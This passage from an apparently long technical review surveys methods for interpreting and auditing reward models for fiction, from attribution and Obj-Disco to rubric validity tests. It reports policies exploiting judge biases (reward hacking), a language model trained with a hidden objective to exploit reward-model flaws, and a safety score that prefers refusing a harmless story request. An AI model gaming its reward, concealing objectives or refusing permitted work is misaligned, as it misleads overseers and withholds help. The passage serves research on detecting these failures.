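Attribution shows what each part added to a score. Nadaf used patching to test whether the largest contributors are also the parts that change the score most when altered. For one preference pair at a time, Nadaf ran the model on the preferred response, replaced one sublayer's activity with its activity on the rejected response, let the later layers run as usual, and recorded how much the score changed. Repeating this for all 64 sublayers gives a second ranking of their importance.

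The table gives the rank correlation between the two rankings. A value of 1 means they have the same order, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse order.

| Quality tested by the pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| **Mean** | **−0.256** | **−0.027** |

Attribution did not predict the effect of patching in either model. On the helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs in the Skywork model had the largest attributions, but the largest patching effects came from the first two MLPs and the first attention sublayer.

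Attribution and patching can differ because attribution counts only what a sublayer adds directly to the score, while patching also includes its effects on later layers. An early layer might add almost nothing directly but encode that the man on the envelope is dead, and every later layer that responds to the strangeness of the letter would then depend on it. The measures can also differ when two sublayers supply the same information. Each may get a large attribution, yet replacing one may change little because the other still supplies that information.

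Nadaf attributes the small patching effects of the late MLPs to redundancy. Redundancy cannot fully explain the result for the last MLP, because no later layer can compensate. Apart from the final rescaling, replacing that MLP's activity should change the score by about the difference in its direct contributions. That difference was 5.6 points on the helpfulness pair, but Nadaf reports almost no change.

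The way the library handles responses of different lengths may explain these results. It matches tokens by position and copies activity only up to the length of the shorter response. If the preferred response is longer, its last token keeps its original activity. The head computes the score from that token, so patching the last MLP has no effect. In the early layers, matching by position replaces one word's activity with a different word's. This could be why patching the first MLP changed the score by 30 points, when the average gap between preferred and rejected responses on helpfulness pairs was only 6.4. Patching responses that differ by a single word, with all the tokens lined up, could test this.

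The sample for these correlations is also very small, as Nadaf acknowledges, with one preference pair per quality in each model, or six tests in total. For ArmoRM, the attributions used the average of its 19 heads, although the model weights the heads according to the prompt. The averages of −0.256 and −0.027 are therefore poor estimates of how often the two measures disagree. The warning against treating attribution as a measure of cause and effect is still sound, because it follows from how the layers depend on one another.

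SARM avoids this problem for its features because they feed directly into the head, so setting one feature's activity to zero changes the score by exactly that feature's contribution. A developer may still not know what in the story activated the feature, since the layers below the encoder are as hard to interpret as those of any other model.

### Watching a policy change during training

Other methods study behaviour instead of the internal calculation. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) introduces Obj-Disco, which starts from a policy already trained on the reward. It uses checkpoints, which are copies of the policy saved at several points in training. If the reward favours some quality, later checkpoints should show more of it. Obj-Disco looks for a short list of plain-language objectives whose weighted sum predicts the original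 reward.

The program builds the list one objective at a time. At the start of each round, it draws 100 random prompts and compares the real reward for each checkpoint's responses with the reward that the current list predicts. The difference is the residual. The program keeps the 25 prompts with the largest average squared residuals, since something missing from the list probably affects the scores there.

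A language model then receives these prompts in batches of three, along with the responses from every checkpoint and, to prevent repeats, the objectives already on the list. It proposes two objectives per batch, each in ten words or fewer. An LLM judge scores the responses on every proposed objective. For each candidate objective, the program fits weights that best predict the real reward at the earlier checkpoints, then tests the prediction on the last one. The candidate with the smallest error goes forward.

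That candidate must pass two checks before it is added to the list. Its scores must be close to the average scores of two judge models given the same description, which is meant to show that the wording is clear. Its average score must also follow a simple curve over training, such as a straight line or a rise that levels off. The program then calculates new residuals and starts the next round.

The "galactic" policy shows why the residual is useful. Suppose the list already contains coherence and vivid description. Stories that mention galaxies would still receive more reward than the list predicts, so the program would select prompts that produced them. The language model would receive a lighthouse story with no galaxies from the first checkpoint and one full of them from the last, and it might propose "increase references to outer space". The method could therefore find the problem without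 anyone suspecting it first. Chen and colleagues did not test the method on stories.

### What "over 90%" measures

Chen and colleagues report that Obj-Disco consistently captures more than 90% of reward behaviour. It would be easy to read this as meaning that the listed objectives explain 90% of the variation in scores. The figure is instead a ratio, which they call Model-Fit. To calculate it, they train a new policy on the discovered objectives, train another on the original reward, and compare how much of the original reward each one earns:

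$$\text{Model-Fit} = \frac{\text{average original reward of the policy trained on the discovered objectives}}{\text{average original reward of the policy trained on the original reward}}$$

For example, if the policy trained on the original reward earns 2.0 and the one trained on the discovered objectives earns 1.84, Model-Fit is 92%. This test is practical because it shows whether the list can replace the reward in training. But the formula does not subtract what the policy earned before training. If that was 1.5, the original reward produced a gain of 0.5 and the discovered objectives produced a gain of 0.34, which is 68% of the improvement.

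The ratio also depends on where the scale starts, which is arbitrary for a reward model. Adding ten points to every score would raise Model-Fit in this example from 92% to almost 99%. Comparisons between methods are more reliable than the percentage, because every method is measured on the same scale. Chen and colleagues compared Obj-Disco with two simpler methods. One asked a language model to list all the objectives at once, and the other proposed many objectives and filtered them. Obj-Disco was the only method that stayed above 90% in every setting in their main figure, although the first of these simpler methods sometimes came close.

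In some of those settings, the researchers built the reward from three known objectives, such as thoroughness and clarity. In others, they used existing reward models for summaries, dialogue, and a mixture of mathematics, code and safety. The setting closest to creative writing used a reward model trained to prefer friendly, witty and humorous answers to ordinary instructions.

### What people could recognise

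The researchers also used human judgements to test whether the discovered objectives reproduce the original behaviour. Participants read a response from a policy trained on the original reward, then chose the most similar of four other responses. Sixteen people made 480 choices in total.

| Source of the response | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| Policy trained on Obj-Disco's objectives | 35.6% |
| Policy trained on objectives from a single request | 27.1% |
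| Policy before this training | 20.6% |
| Policy trained on filtered objectives | 16.7% |

Random guessing would pick each of the four policies 25% of the time. Obj-Disco's lead is real but modest, and people chose another policy's response almost two-thirds of the time. They may have found the responses hard to tell apart. That would be a good sign if all four policies had learned the same behaviour, but one of them had not been through this training and was still chosen a fifth of the time.

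A second study tested whether people could recognise an objective from examples. Obj-Disco picks sample responses that follow the overall trend and come from varied prompts. With these examples, 20 participants identified the right objective among four options 39.9% of the time, compared with 25.5% for randomly selected examples, which is no better than guessing. Even with Obj-Disco's examples, most attempts failed, although the objectives were written in plain English.

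### A hidden safety problem

The strongest evidence for Obj-Disco comes from a reward model trained for helpfulness. Chen and colleagues used the model to train a policy on conversations that include harmful requests, then ran Obj-Disco 34 times. An LLM judge flagged at least one harmful objective, such as "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts", in 58.8% of the runs. The filtering method found one in 20.6% of runs, and the single request found none.

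Searching where the residual was largest probably contributed to this success. Obj-Disco flagged a harmful objective in 58.8% of runs with that search and in 32.4% with randomly chosen prompts, though the difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Choosing from a prepared list of 15 objectives found one in 44.1% of runs, and chance could easily explain the difference between that and 58.8%. An open search is most useful when nobody knows which objectives to list.

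A developer who runs the method once would miss the problem about 41% of the time. Three independent runs would all miss it only about 7% of the time, so the method is worth repeating. But separate runs can be hard to reconcile. According to one run, training increased permissiveness about illegal acts, while another listed "reduce explicit endorsement of illegal or harmful activities" along with an increase in prejudiced language.

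The researchers then tried to repair the reward. They took a list from one run, replaced its harmful objective with one that discouraged harmful advice, and trained the policy again on the original objectives and the replacement. Ten more runs of Obj-Disco found no harmful objective. If one were still present, ten misses in a row would be very unlikely at the earlier detection rate, so the change probably worked, at least for problems this method can find.

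Obj-Disco can find only what changed in the policy during training. If a reward model would give high marks for foreshadowing but the policy never learned to foreshadow, the checkpoints contain no trend to describe. The check on wording rejects an objective when the judges' scores differ too much. In fiction, an objective such as "the surprise feels earned" might fail for that reason even if the reward model strongly favours it.

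### Scoring every possible one-word answer

Obj-Disco relies on a language model to propose the right objective. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, avoided the need for proposals by testing every possible one-token answer to a question. They had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a response to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were about 128,000 answers for each model based on Llama 3 and about 256,000 for each one based on Gemma 2.

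The models disagreed considerably, even though they had similar purposes and nine of the ten ranked in the top 20 on the same leaderboard. In a follow-up, the researchers had the models rank about 7,500 people, things and concepts from Wikipedia, and compared the results with a human ranking based on 1.8 million choices by website visitors. The average rank correlation was 0.55 between two models and 0.29 between a model and the human ranking. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, while ArmoRM ranked *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first and another model ranked "Sports bra" first.

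Some of the patterns would be hard to find with a prepared list of qualities. Most models gave higher scores to words that are more common in English, including in answers to the question about the worst thing ever. After the researchers adjusted for whether words were positive or negative, the effect remained significant in two to eight of the ten models, depending on the question. The study did not test longer texts, but if the preference extends to them, it could push a policy towards plainer vocabulary.

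A more troubling result is that the models ranked "Black people" far lower than visitors to the website did, at about 6,600 on average compared with about 200. The visitors were not a representative sample, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to sampling alone. Christian and colleagues suggest that training against harmful content may teach reward models to penalize any mention of groups that often appear in abusive text. A reward model with this bias could discourage stories about those groups, and a rubric would probably not reveal the bias.

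The search is complete only for single tokens. A reward model learns from full responses, so its score for one isolated word may reflect how it handles unusual input. It might also give "Galactic" an ordinary score as an answer to a question but a large bonus in the middle of a story. The researchers searched longer answers with an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. Many of the highest-scoring answers it found contained emojis or were ungrammatical. These answers expose real weaknesses in the reward model, but a policy that starts from fluent English may never write anything like them.

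### Describing the votes, and simplifying the reward

A developer can also study the preference data before training a reward model on it. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) does this with the same kind of analysis that gave Fein and colleagues their 32 features for LitBench stories. Movva and colleagues found that preferences vary with the source of the data. Reddit users liked jokes and informality, for example, while annotators in some other datasets did not.

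A description of the votes helps explain what a reward model could have learned, but the model may learn something else. Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on the same language model ranked words more similarly than their leaderboard positions would predict. They infer that some biases come from the language model itself, and no description of the votes would show those biases.

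An earlier paper, *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Erik Jenner and Adam Gleave, 2022), proposes simplifying a reward function before anyone looks at it. Different reward functions can encourage exactly the same behaviour, so the method searches among these equivalent functions for one that is easier to understand, and then plots it. Jenner and Gleave worked with small simulated environments, where a plot can show most of the reward at once.

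A reward model may give all stories about lighthouses two points more than all stories about dentists. This doesn't affect GRPO, which compares only responses to the same prompt. Subtracting each prompt's average score before searching for patterns would remove the difference, so a developer wouldn't mistake it for a preference the policy can exploit.

### Choosing a method for stories

The methods need different kinds of access, and each can miss something different.

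| Method | Access needed | Reported cost | What it can miss | Tested on stories? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution by sublayer | The reward model's weights | About 10 seconds per pair | Effects that pass through later layers | No |
| Patching | The reward model's weights | About 30 minutes per pair for 64 sublayers | Parts that can stand in for one another | No |
| SARM | Preference pairs and a language model to retrain | 40 hours on a consumer graphics card and 40 on a data-centre one | Whatever an existing reward model does differently | No |
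| Obj-Disco | The reward's scores and saved checkpoints of a policy | Many calls to an LLM judge in every round, with no total given | Qualities that the policy did not change | No |
| Scoring every token | The reward's scores | 128,000 to 256,000 scores per question | Anything that takes more than one word | No |
| Describing preference data | Responses and people's choices | Not compared here | What the reward model learned from elsewhere | Yes, on LitBench |

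For someone who already has a reward model for stories, Obj-Disco seems the most promising place to start. It works without the model's weights, and its results are statements that a writer could compare with finished stories. Attribution takes little enough compute to run on every pair, but its results would need an autoencoder, and then a test of the autoencoder's labels, before a writer could learn anything from them.

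Only the description of preference data has been tried on stories, and it describes what Reddit users voted for. The LitBench reward model would be a good first test for the other methods because Baldo and colleagues have already found one of its mistakes. If Obj-Disco were run on checkpoints from their policy and did not report an increase in stories about space, a developer would have little reason to trust its list for a reward model whose mistakes nobody knows.

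## Testing whether a part measures what its name says

A readable label can be wrong, so a head labelled "plot coherence", a criterion about foreshadowing and an autoencoder feature named by GPT-4o all need the same check.

To audit one component, an auditor can first build pairs of texts that differ in a single quality, then check that the component's score changes when the quality it is named for changes and stays the same when only other qualities change. Next, the auditor predicts how altering the component or its training data will affect the reward, makes the alteration, and compares the result with the prediction. Finally, the auditor repeats the tests on the kind of text a trained policy writes.

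### Changing one quality at a time

In the lighthouse novel, the keeper signs for his coal with his left hand in chapter 3, and chapter 17 depends on his being left-handed. Changing "left" to "right" in chapter 3 damages the plot without affecting the prose, dialogue or word count, so a plot-coherence component should give the edited novel a lower score. The auditor also needs a harmless edit of the same size, such as changing the coal to firewood. If that edit lowers the score just as much, the first drop is little evidence that the component measures plot coherence.

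Most qualities are harder to isolate. Deleting the clue would also shorten the chapter, and making a twist easier to guess usually changes the plot. Human readers should therefore confirm what each edit changed.

Psychologists call the two requirements in the second step convergent and discriminant validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains them using benchmarks. Scores on two mathematics tests should rise and fall together, and more closely than either does with scores on a history quiz. The table applies both requirements to two components, with invented figures for the average change on a ten-point scale.

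| Edit | "Plot coherence" | "Prose" |
|---|---|---|
| The left hand becomes the right hand | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| Stock phrases replace the description of the storm | −1.8 | −2.5 |
| The coal becomes firewood | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The prose component behaves as its name suggests. The coherence component's score falls when the plot is broken, but it falls almost as far when only the sentences get worse, so a policy could raise it by polishing its prose. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested for this fault in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* They used 18 kinds of edit, each aimed at a particular quality, and found that language models did confuse one criterion with another.

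A component can also fail because its score hardly changes. A judge that gives every story the same score is stable but useless. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured how often each of seven LLM judges kept its verdict after an edit that should not matter, and how often it changed its verdict after an edit that should matter. The judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence, and human annotators determined which edits changed the right answer.

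With cut-offs set to make the judges about equally stable, the judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of the irrelevant edits but changed them after only 31.9% of the relevant ones. They were better at detecting when a claim covered more cases ("in all basins" instead of "in this basin") than when it sounded more certain. Scientific claims differ greatly from fiction, but a judge of stories could have the same weakness, and a test that used only irrelevant edits would not reveal it.

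### How many pairs, and what about length?

Suppose a plot-coherence component prefers the coherent version in 65% of edited pairs. With $n$ pairs and a success rate $p$, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

| Number of pairs | Margin | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 16 points | 49% to 81% |
| 200 | 7 points | 58% to 72% |

With 35 pairs, the component's results might be due to chance. Chance is a poor explanation when there are 200 pairs, but the component may still be measuring the wrong thing.

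If the auditor made most of the incoherent versions by deleting a passage that links two events, the coherent version might be longer in 130 of the 200 pairs. A component that always picks the longer text would then be right on 65% of the pairs and would pass. Splitting the results by length would reveal the problem, because the component would be right on all 130 pairs where the coherent version is longer and wrong on the other 70.

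| | Coherent version longer (130 pairs) | Coherent version shorter (70 pairs) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component that measures coherence | 85 right | 45 right | 65% |
| Component that measures length | 130 right | 0 right | 65% |

The figure is realistic because it matches the one for LitBench before Fein and colleagues corrected for length. In their study of judges, Chen and colleagues also tested simple predictors that use only a text's surface form. These reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public datasets.

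Correcting for length can go wrong too. RewardBench, the benchmark used for ArmoRM, was built to keep preferred responses from being longer than rejected ones. The same study found that choosing the shorter response was then right on 59.7% of pairs. It is safer to make the better version longer in half the pairs and shorter in the other half, because a component that tracks length in either direction would then score 50%.

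A full audit needs more pairs than the table suggests. With five components and 200 edited pairs for each quality, the auditor has to make 1,000 pairs and collect 5,000 comparisons. Of the 25 combinations of component and quality, 20 test whether a component's score stays the same when a different quality is edited. At the usual 5% threshold, about one of those 20 tests would raise a false alarm by chance.

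### When one impression colours every score

Teachers who like an essay may mark its spelling, argument and structure all a little too high. Psychologists call this the halo effect, a term that *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces to Edward Thorndike's work in 1920. If an LLM judge shows the same effect, its separate rubric scores may mostly reflect one overall impression.

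An early sign came from *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), which asked LLM judges for an overall preference and for separate preferences on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness. The style scores correlated perfectly with the overall scores, while the conciseness scores correlated with them only weakly. The overall impression may have influenced the style scores, or style may have determined the overall preference, and the correlation doesn't show which. Real quality also produces some correlation, because good writers tend to do several things well.

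Sunkavalli (2026), a preprint by an independent researcher titled *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried to remove that second source of correlation. Twelve LLM judges scored student essays in Portuguese and English. A statistical model estimated each essay's quality and each judge's severity. Halo was measured as the correlation that remained among a judge's scores on separate criteria after accounting for both. Asking about each criterion in a separate call halved this correlation. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate calls in its main experiments for this reason.

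If separate calls to the judge cut the correlation between errors from 0.3 to 0.15, 20 criteria would be equivalent to about five independent ones instead of three. The judge still reads the same polished sentences in every call, which may be why some of the halo effect remained.

Human scoring would not necessarily be better. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that the judges had at least as much halo as trained human raters, but a second comparison, which used the same scoring scheme for both, found no credible evidence that the judges had more. Averaging repeated calls made a judge's scores more consistent, but not as accurate as a trained person's, so an auditor can't fix a mislabelled component by asking the same question again.

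### Agreement with readers on each criterion

If people can recognise a quality, a component named after it should rank stories roughly as they do. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared an LLM judge with human readers on 11 qualities of human-written stories. The highest Kendall correlation was 0.31, for elaboration. The correlation for surprise was 0.01, so stories the judge rated most surprising were no more likely than others to surprise readers. Including this judge's surprise score in a reward would add noise labelled as surprise.

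Other studies found closer agreement. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, describes one in which models and people rated stories for psychological depth. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.51, and a correlation of 0.68 for empathy. The studies used different stories and statistics, so their figures are not directly comparable, but in each of them agreement depended heavily on the quality being rated, which an average over all the criteria would hide.

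The survey also describes a study of 1,056 stories in which LLM ratings ranked story-writing systems much as people did, but agreed only moderately or weakly with people about single stories. GRPO depends on comparing single stories, so a judge that is reliable only on averages over many stories could reward the wrong story in each group.

Disagreement among readers limits how closely any component can match them, so low agreement with readers doesn't always mean the judge is flawed. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three students of Korean language and literature scored 30 essays with a detailed rubric but agreed only weakly on the two creativity criteria. The auditor should measure agreement among readers first, and may have to conclude that a criterion is too vague for anyone to score.

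### Which features does the reward follow?

An auditor can also test a complete reward model against a list of named features. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, divided such a list into features that developers intend to reward and "spoiler" features that a model may pick up by accident. They studied an open reward model trained partly on a dataset of 160,800 preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo labelled every response for these two intended features and for 17 spoilers, including eloquence and positive tone. The researchers then fitted

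$$r = \alpha_{\text{prompt}} + \sum_f \beta_f\, x_f + \varepsilon$$

where $x_f$ is 1 if the response has feature $f$ and 0 otherwise, $\alpha_{\text{prompt}}$ absorbs differences between prompts, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the features leave unexplained. Each $\beta_f$ estimates how many points a feature is worth when the others stay the same.

The estimate for harmlessness was −0.85 in an earlier version of the reward model, which was not trained on this dataset, and +2.09 in the later one. The estimate for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training therefore moved the reward towards what its developers wanted, although eloquence still increased it.

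A regression can't establish that a feature causes the reward, because responses with that feature may also differ in other ways nobody labelled. For a more direct test, Revel and colleagues had another language model change the style of 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning. They analysed only the pairs whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels stayed the same. The reward model's agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%.

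Of the features tested, only tone had a statistically significant effect. When the preferred response became less positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to the wrong response rose by 13%. When the rejected response became more positive, they rose by 12%, according to the formula (the accompanying sentence mistakenly refers to preferred responses). These effects are small and would raise a 10% risk to about 11%. But a reward model for fiction with this bias would favour the more cheerful of two equally good funeral scenes.

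The 26% of original pairs on which the reward model disagreed with people are harder to interpret, because some of the human labels may be noisy. When both versions of the reward model disagreed with the human label, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the label only 34% of the time, compared with 86% when both versions agreed with it. This possible noise is a good reason to audit with edited pairs, where the auditor knows which text is better and why.

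### Does the score depend on the brief?

A well-written story can still fail if it doesn't follow its prompt. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (NeurIPS 2025), Mao, Xu and colleagues tested whether a reward model takes the prompt into account. They took pairs of responses from an eight-billion-parameter reward model's training data, replaced each prompt with an unrelated one, and had the model score the responses. The gaps between the two responses' scores stayed centred on their original values, so the model was judging the responses largely without regard to the prompt.

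Mao and colleagues then split each gap into a prompt-free part, which is the same for every prompt, and a prompt-related part, which is the remainder. If $\Delta r(x)$ is the gap between two responses under prompt $x$, the prompt-free part $\Delta r_{\text{free}}$ is the number that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sigma\big(\Delta r(x) - \Delta r_{\text{free}}\big)\Big] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

After subtraction, the reward model gives the two responses the same average score across prompts. The average gives more weight to prompts that were more likely to have produced the responses.

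A reward model might score a ghost story and a comedy under two equally weighted briefs. The ghost story leads by 3 points when the brief asks for a ghost story and by 1 when it asks for a comedy. The prompt-free gap is the average of these leads, 2, which leaves prompt-related gaps of +1 and −1. The prompt-related part favors the requested genre both times, but the prompt-free part is larger. Under the comedy brief, the Bradley–Terry formula therefore still gives the ghost story a 73% chance of winning.

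A policy trained on such a reward could learn to write ghost stories whatever the user asks for. Subtracting each prompt's average score would not remove the bias, because it scores some responses higher than others to the same prompt. The reward for "galactic" that Baldo and colleagues found looks like this sort of preference, though nobody has applied the split to the LitBench reward model.

To reduce the problem, Mao and colleagues trained reward models mainly on pairs with a small prompt-free gap. In one test, the preferred response was the longer one in 80% of the training pairs. With ordinary training, the model quickly came to prefer longer responses and averaged 50.6% on RewardBench, compared with 55.8% for their method. In a larger experiment with 300,000 ordinary pairs, their method raised the average from 72% to 82%. The researchers acknowledge that adding two parts together may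 not suit every reward model, and they advise against using the prompt-related part alone as a score.

How large the prompt-free part should be depends on the component. It should be large for "prose", since a clumsy sentence is clumsy under any brief, and close to zero for "follows the brief". Treating a large prompt-free gap as a sign of prejudice, as they do, is therefore too strict for fiction. An auditor can check a component with little effort by scoring each story against another story's brief. If the "follows the brief" score barely changes, the label is wrong.

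### Altering the training data

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) altered the preference data and trained new reward models on it, whereas multiplying the weight of one SARM feature or patching one layer changes an existing model. They first trained a sparse autoencoder on the internal states of a reward model that had been trained on about 102,000 safety-related pairs. They then looked for the features whose activity differed most between preferred and rejected responses, had GPT-4o rate these for relevance to safety, and kept the 32 that received the top rating.

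If these features track safety, a reward model should learn about safety from the pairs in which they differ most. Reversing the labels on those pairs should therefore damage the model's judgement of safety without affecting its other abilities. The table gives RewardBench scores for a one-billion-parameter model after the researchers reversed 5% of the labels, choosing the pairs in several different ways.

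| Pairs with reversed labels | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| Random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| Chosen by a small language model's ratings | 91.9 | 76.8 |
| Chosen by the gap in reward | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| Chosen by the 32 safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Only the last method produced the predicted pattern, and a three-billion-parameter model gave a similar result. This is good evidence that the 32 features as a group carry information about safety, but it cannot show that each one is labelled correctly, because a few mislabelled features would hardly affect which pairs were chosen.

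Shi and colleagues tested one feature separately by multiplying its activity by five. Scores for preferred responses rose by an average of 1.04 points in 20 safety pairs and 0.02 points in 20 ordinary chat pairs. Like the similar test of SARM, this mainly shows where the feature is active.

One of their printed examples suggests a problem for fiction. A user asks how to "poison the atmosphere in a story". The preferred reply recommends dark descriptions and a sense of foreboding, while the rejected one takes "poison" literally and refuses to help harm living beings. The safety score is wrongly higher for the refusal, though in another example, about stabbing an enemy in a video game, it is correctly higher for the helpful answer.

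The same score can be used to clean a dataset. When the researchers removed the 4% of pairs with the lowest safety scores, the smaller model's safety result rose from 92.3 to 94.2. But a cut large enough to include the pair about the story's atmosphere would remove an example that teaches a reward model to tolerate dark fiction. Before using such features on stories, an auditor should test them on villains, murders and threats that belong in the plot.

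### Repeating the tests on a policy's own stories

A component that passes its tests on human-written stories may still fail on the stories it is meant to score in training. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) compared responses from before and after reinforcement learning by their positions in a reward model's internal space. Responses that GPT-4 had identified as reward hacking lay far from the responses produced before reinforcement learning and formed a separate group. Test pairs made from ordinary text would not test that region.

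The auditor can take stories from several checkpoints of a policy and edit them in the same ways as before. In a story from a late checkpoint that is full of galaxies, the coherence score should still fall when a character's left hand becomes the right, and the originality score should not rise when the only change is adding "galactic". Some failures appear only while a policy is training against the component, so passing this step lowers the risk but doesn't remove it.

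Human readers should score these stories as well. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* found LLM judges inadequate for evaluating stories written by language models, so the judge that applies a criterion should not be the only check on that criterion.

### An audit with a known answer

Usually nobody can tell whether an audit missed something. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic avoided this problem by giving a language model a hidden objective for auditors to find. They trained the model on documents that described invented flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model also exploited some of the others, though its training had never rewarded it for doing so.

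Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, tests of the model's behaviour and searches of its training data. The team that failed had access to neither the model's weights nor its training data. Four teams are too few to show which method works best, but the result suggests such access matters a great deal.

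The teams audited a policy whose objective concerned reward models, but they did not audit a reward model, so their success is only indirect evidence that auditors could find a mislabelled component in one. A direct test would be easy to set up. Mao and colleagues' dataset has a known length bias, with the longer response winning 80% of the time. Someone could train a reward model on a set of stories with a similar bias, label its score "plot coherence", and give it to auditors who have not been told about the bias.

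## Training against the parts and watching for exploitation

An audit tests a component on texts the auditor chose, so it may include only one or two examples of a rare kind of story that the component scores too highly. During training, the policy writes the texts, and it can learn to write almost nothing but that kind of story.

Suppose a judge of prose scores stories from 0 to 1 and adds 0.5 whenever a story contains the phrase "silver light". If one story in a hundred contains it, an audit of 200 stories would include about two with the phrase, so the judge would look accurate. The policy then writes four stories for the lighthouse prompt, and the phrase happens to appear in the weakest.

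| Story | Real quality | Judge's score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.025 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.125 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.125 |
| 4, with "silver light" | 0.4 | 0.9 | +0.275 |

Only the worst story has a positive advantage, so the update makes the policy more likely to write "silver light" again.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$ as

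$$J(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \varepsilon$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality, $B$ is the judge's bias and $\varepsilon$ is noise. In their definition, reward hacking occurs when the average of $B$ rises during training while the average of $r_{\text{true}}$ stays level or falls. Noise does less harm than bias because it favours no particular kind of text. It slows training, but a policy can't learn to produce it.

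A story's score may not match its quality for two reasons. The judge may wrongly mark a criterion as met, or the story may meet every criterion and still be worse. A more accurate judge can fix only the first problem.

### Earlier work on overoptimised rewards

Researchers measured this problem in ordinary reward models before rubric rewards became common. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), a large "gold" reward model took the place of human readers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its preference labels, optimised against those models, and used the gold model to check the results. As *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains, the smaller model's score almost always rises, but real quality may not. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem.

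The gold model is a stand-in for people. Gao, Schulman and Hilton point out that human labellers may choose answers that only appear to match what they want, and that the experiments do not capture the resulting errors.

Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) studied rewards made of several components in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes an adapted version of their method. The developer first trains policies to raise a reward without restraint and plots the reward score against a more trusted evaluation. The plot shows a "proxy point", beyond which a higher score no longer means better output. The developer then does a second training run, aiming to reach that point without exceeding it.

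The usual way to enforce such a limit is to let the training algorithm adjust each component's weight. If an originality score stops being informative above 7 out of 10, its weight rises while the stories score below 7 and falls once they score above it. But to find the limit, the developer needs an evaluation that stays reliable after the component has failed, which for fiction probably means paying people to judge the stories.

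### When the judge credits what is not there

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, published in May 2026 by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, describes an experiment that separates the judge's mistakes from the rubric's. The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter policy on about 12,500 medical prompts and another on about 19,800 science prompts, each prompt with its own rubric. They ran the training in each domain once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models then applied the same rubrics to the same responses.

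The weak judge might have passed an ordinary audit in medicine. On responses from the untrained policy, it agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and wrongly credited 10.3%. The stronger judge agreed on 92.1%.

Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the training judge had just begun to credit, to see what the policy was learning. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel models reject.

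| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the policy's apparent new successes were grading errors by the judge. On HealthBench, a separate benchmark of medical conversations, that policy's score peaked at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger judge kept improving to the end.

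Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three groups of similar size. In the largest (36%), the response met only part of a criterion that asked for several things. In another, the judge treated something as stated when it was only implied or missing, and in the third, it accepted a match that was too loose. A judge of the lighthouse novel could make all three mistakes with the criterion "chapter 3 shows that the keeper is left-handed, and nobody comments on it". It might overlook a comment from the boatman, infer from chapter 17 that the keeper is left-handed, or accept any mention of hands. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions.

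In June, Wang, Hao and colleagues tested what happens when the bias is known in advance. They built a training environment called CHERRL, in which one judge scores the response normally and another adds 0.5 if it detects a chosen feature. Because they recorded the two scores separately, they could see when the policy began to earn the bonus instead of improving. They tested biases toward particular words, blessing phrases, a set format, and self-praise, but not verbosity, which they mention as a known bias of LLM judges.

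They trained a four-billion-parameter policy with each bias on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs.

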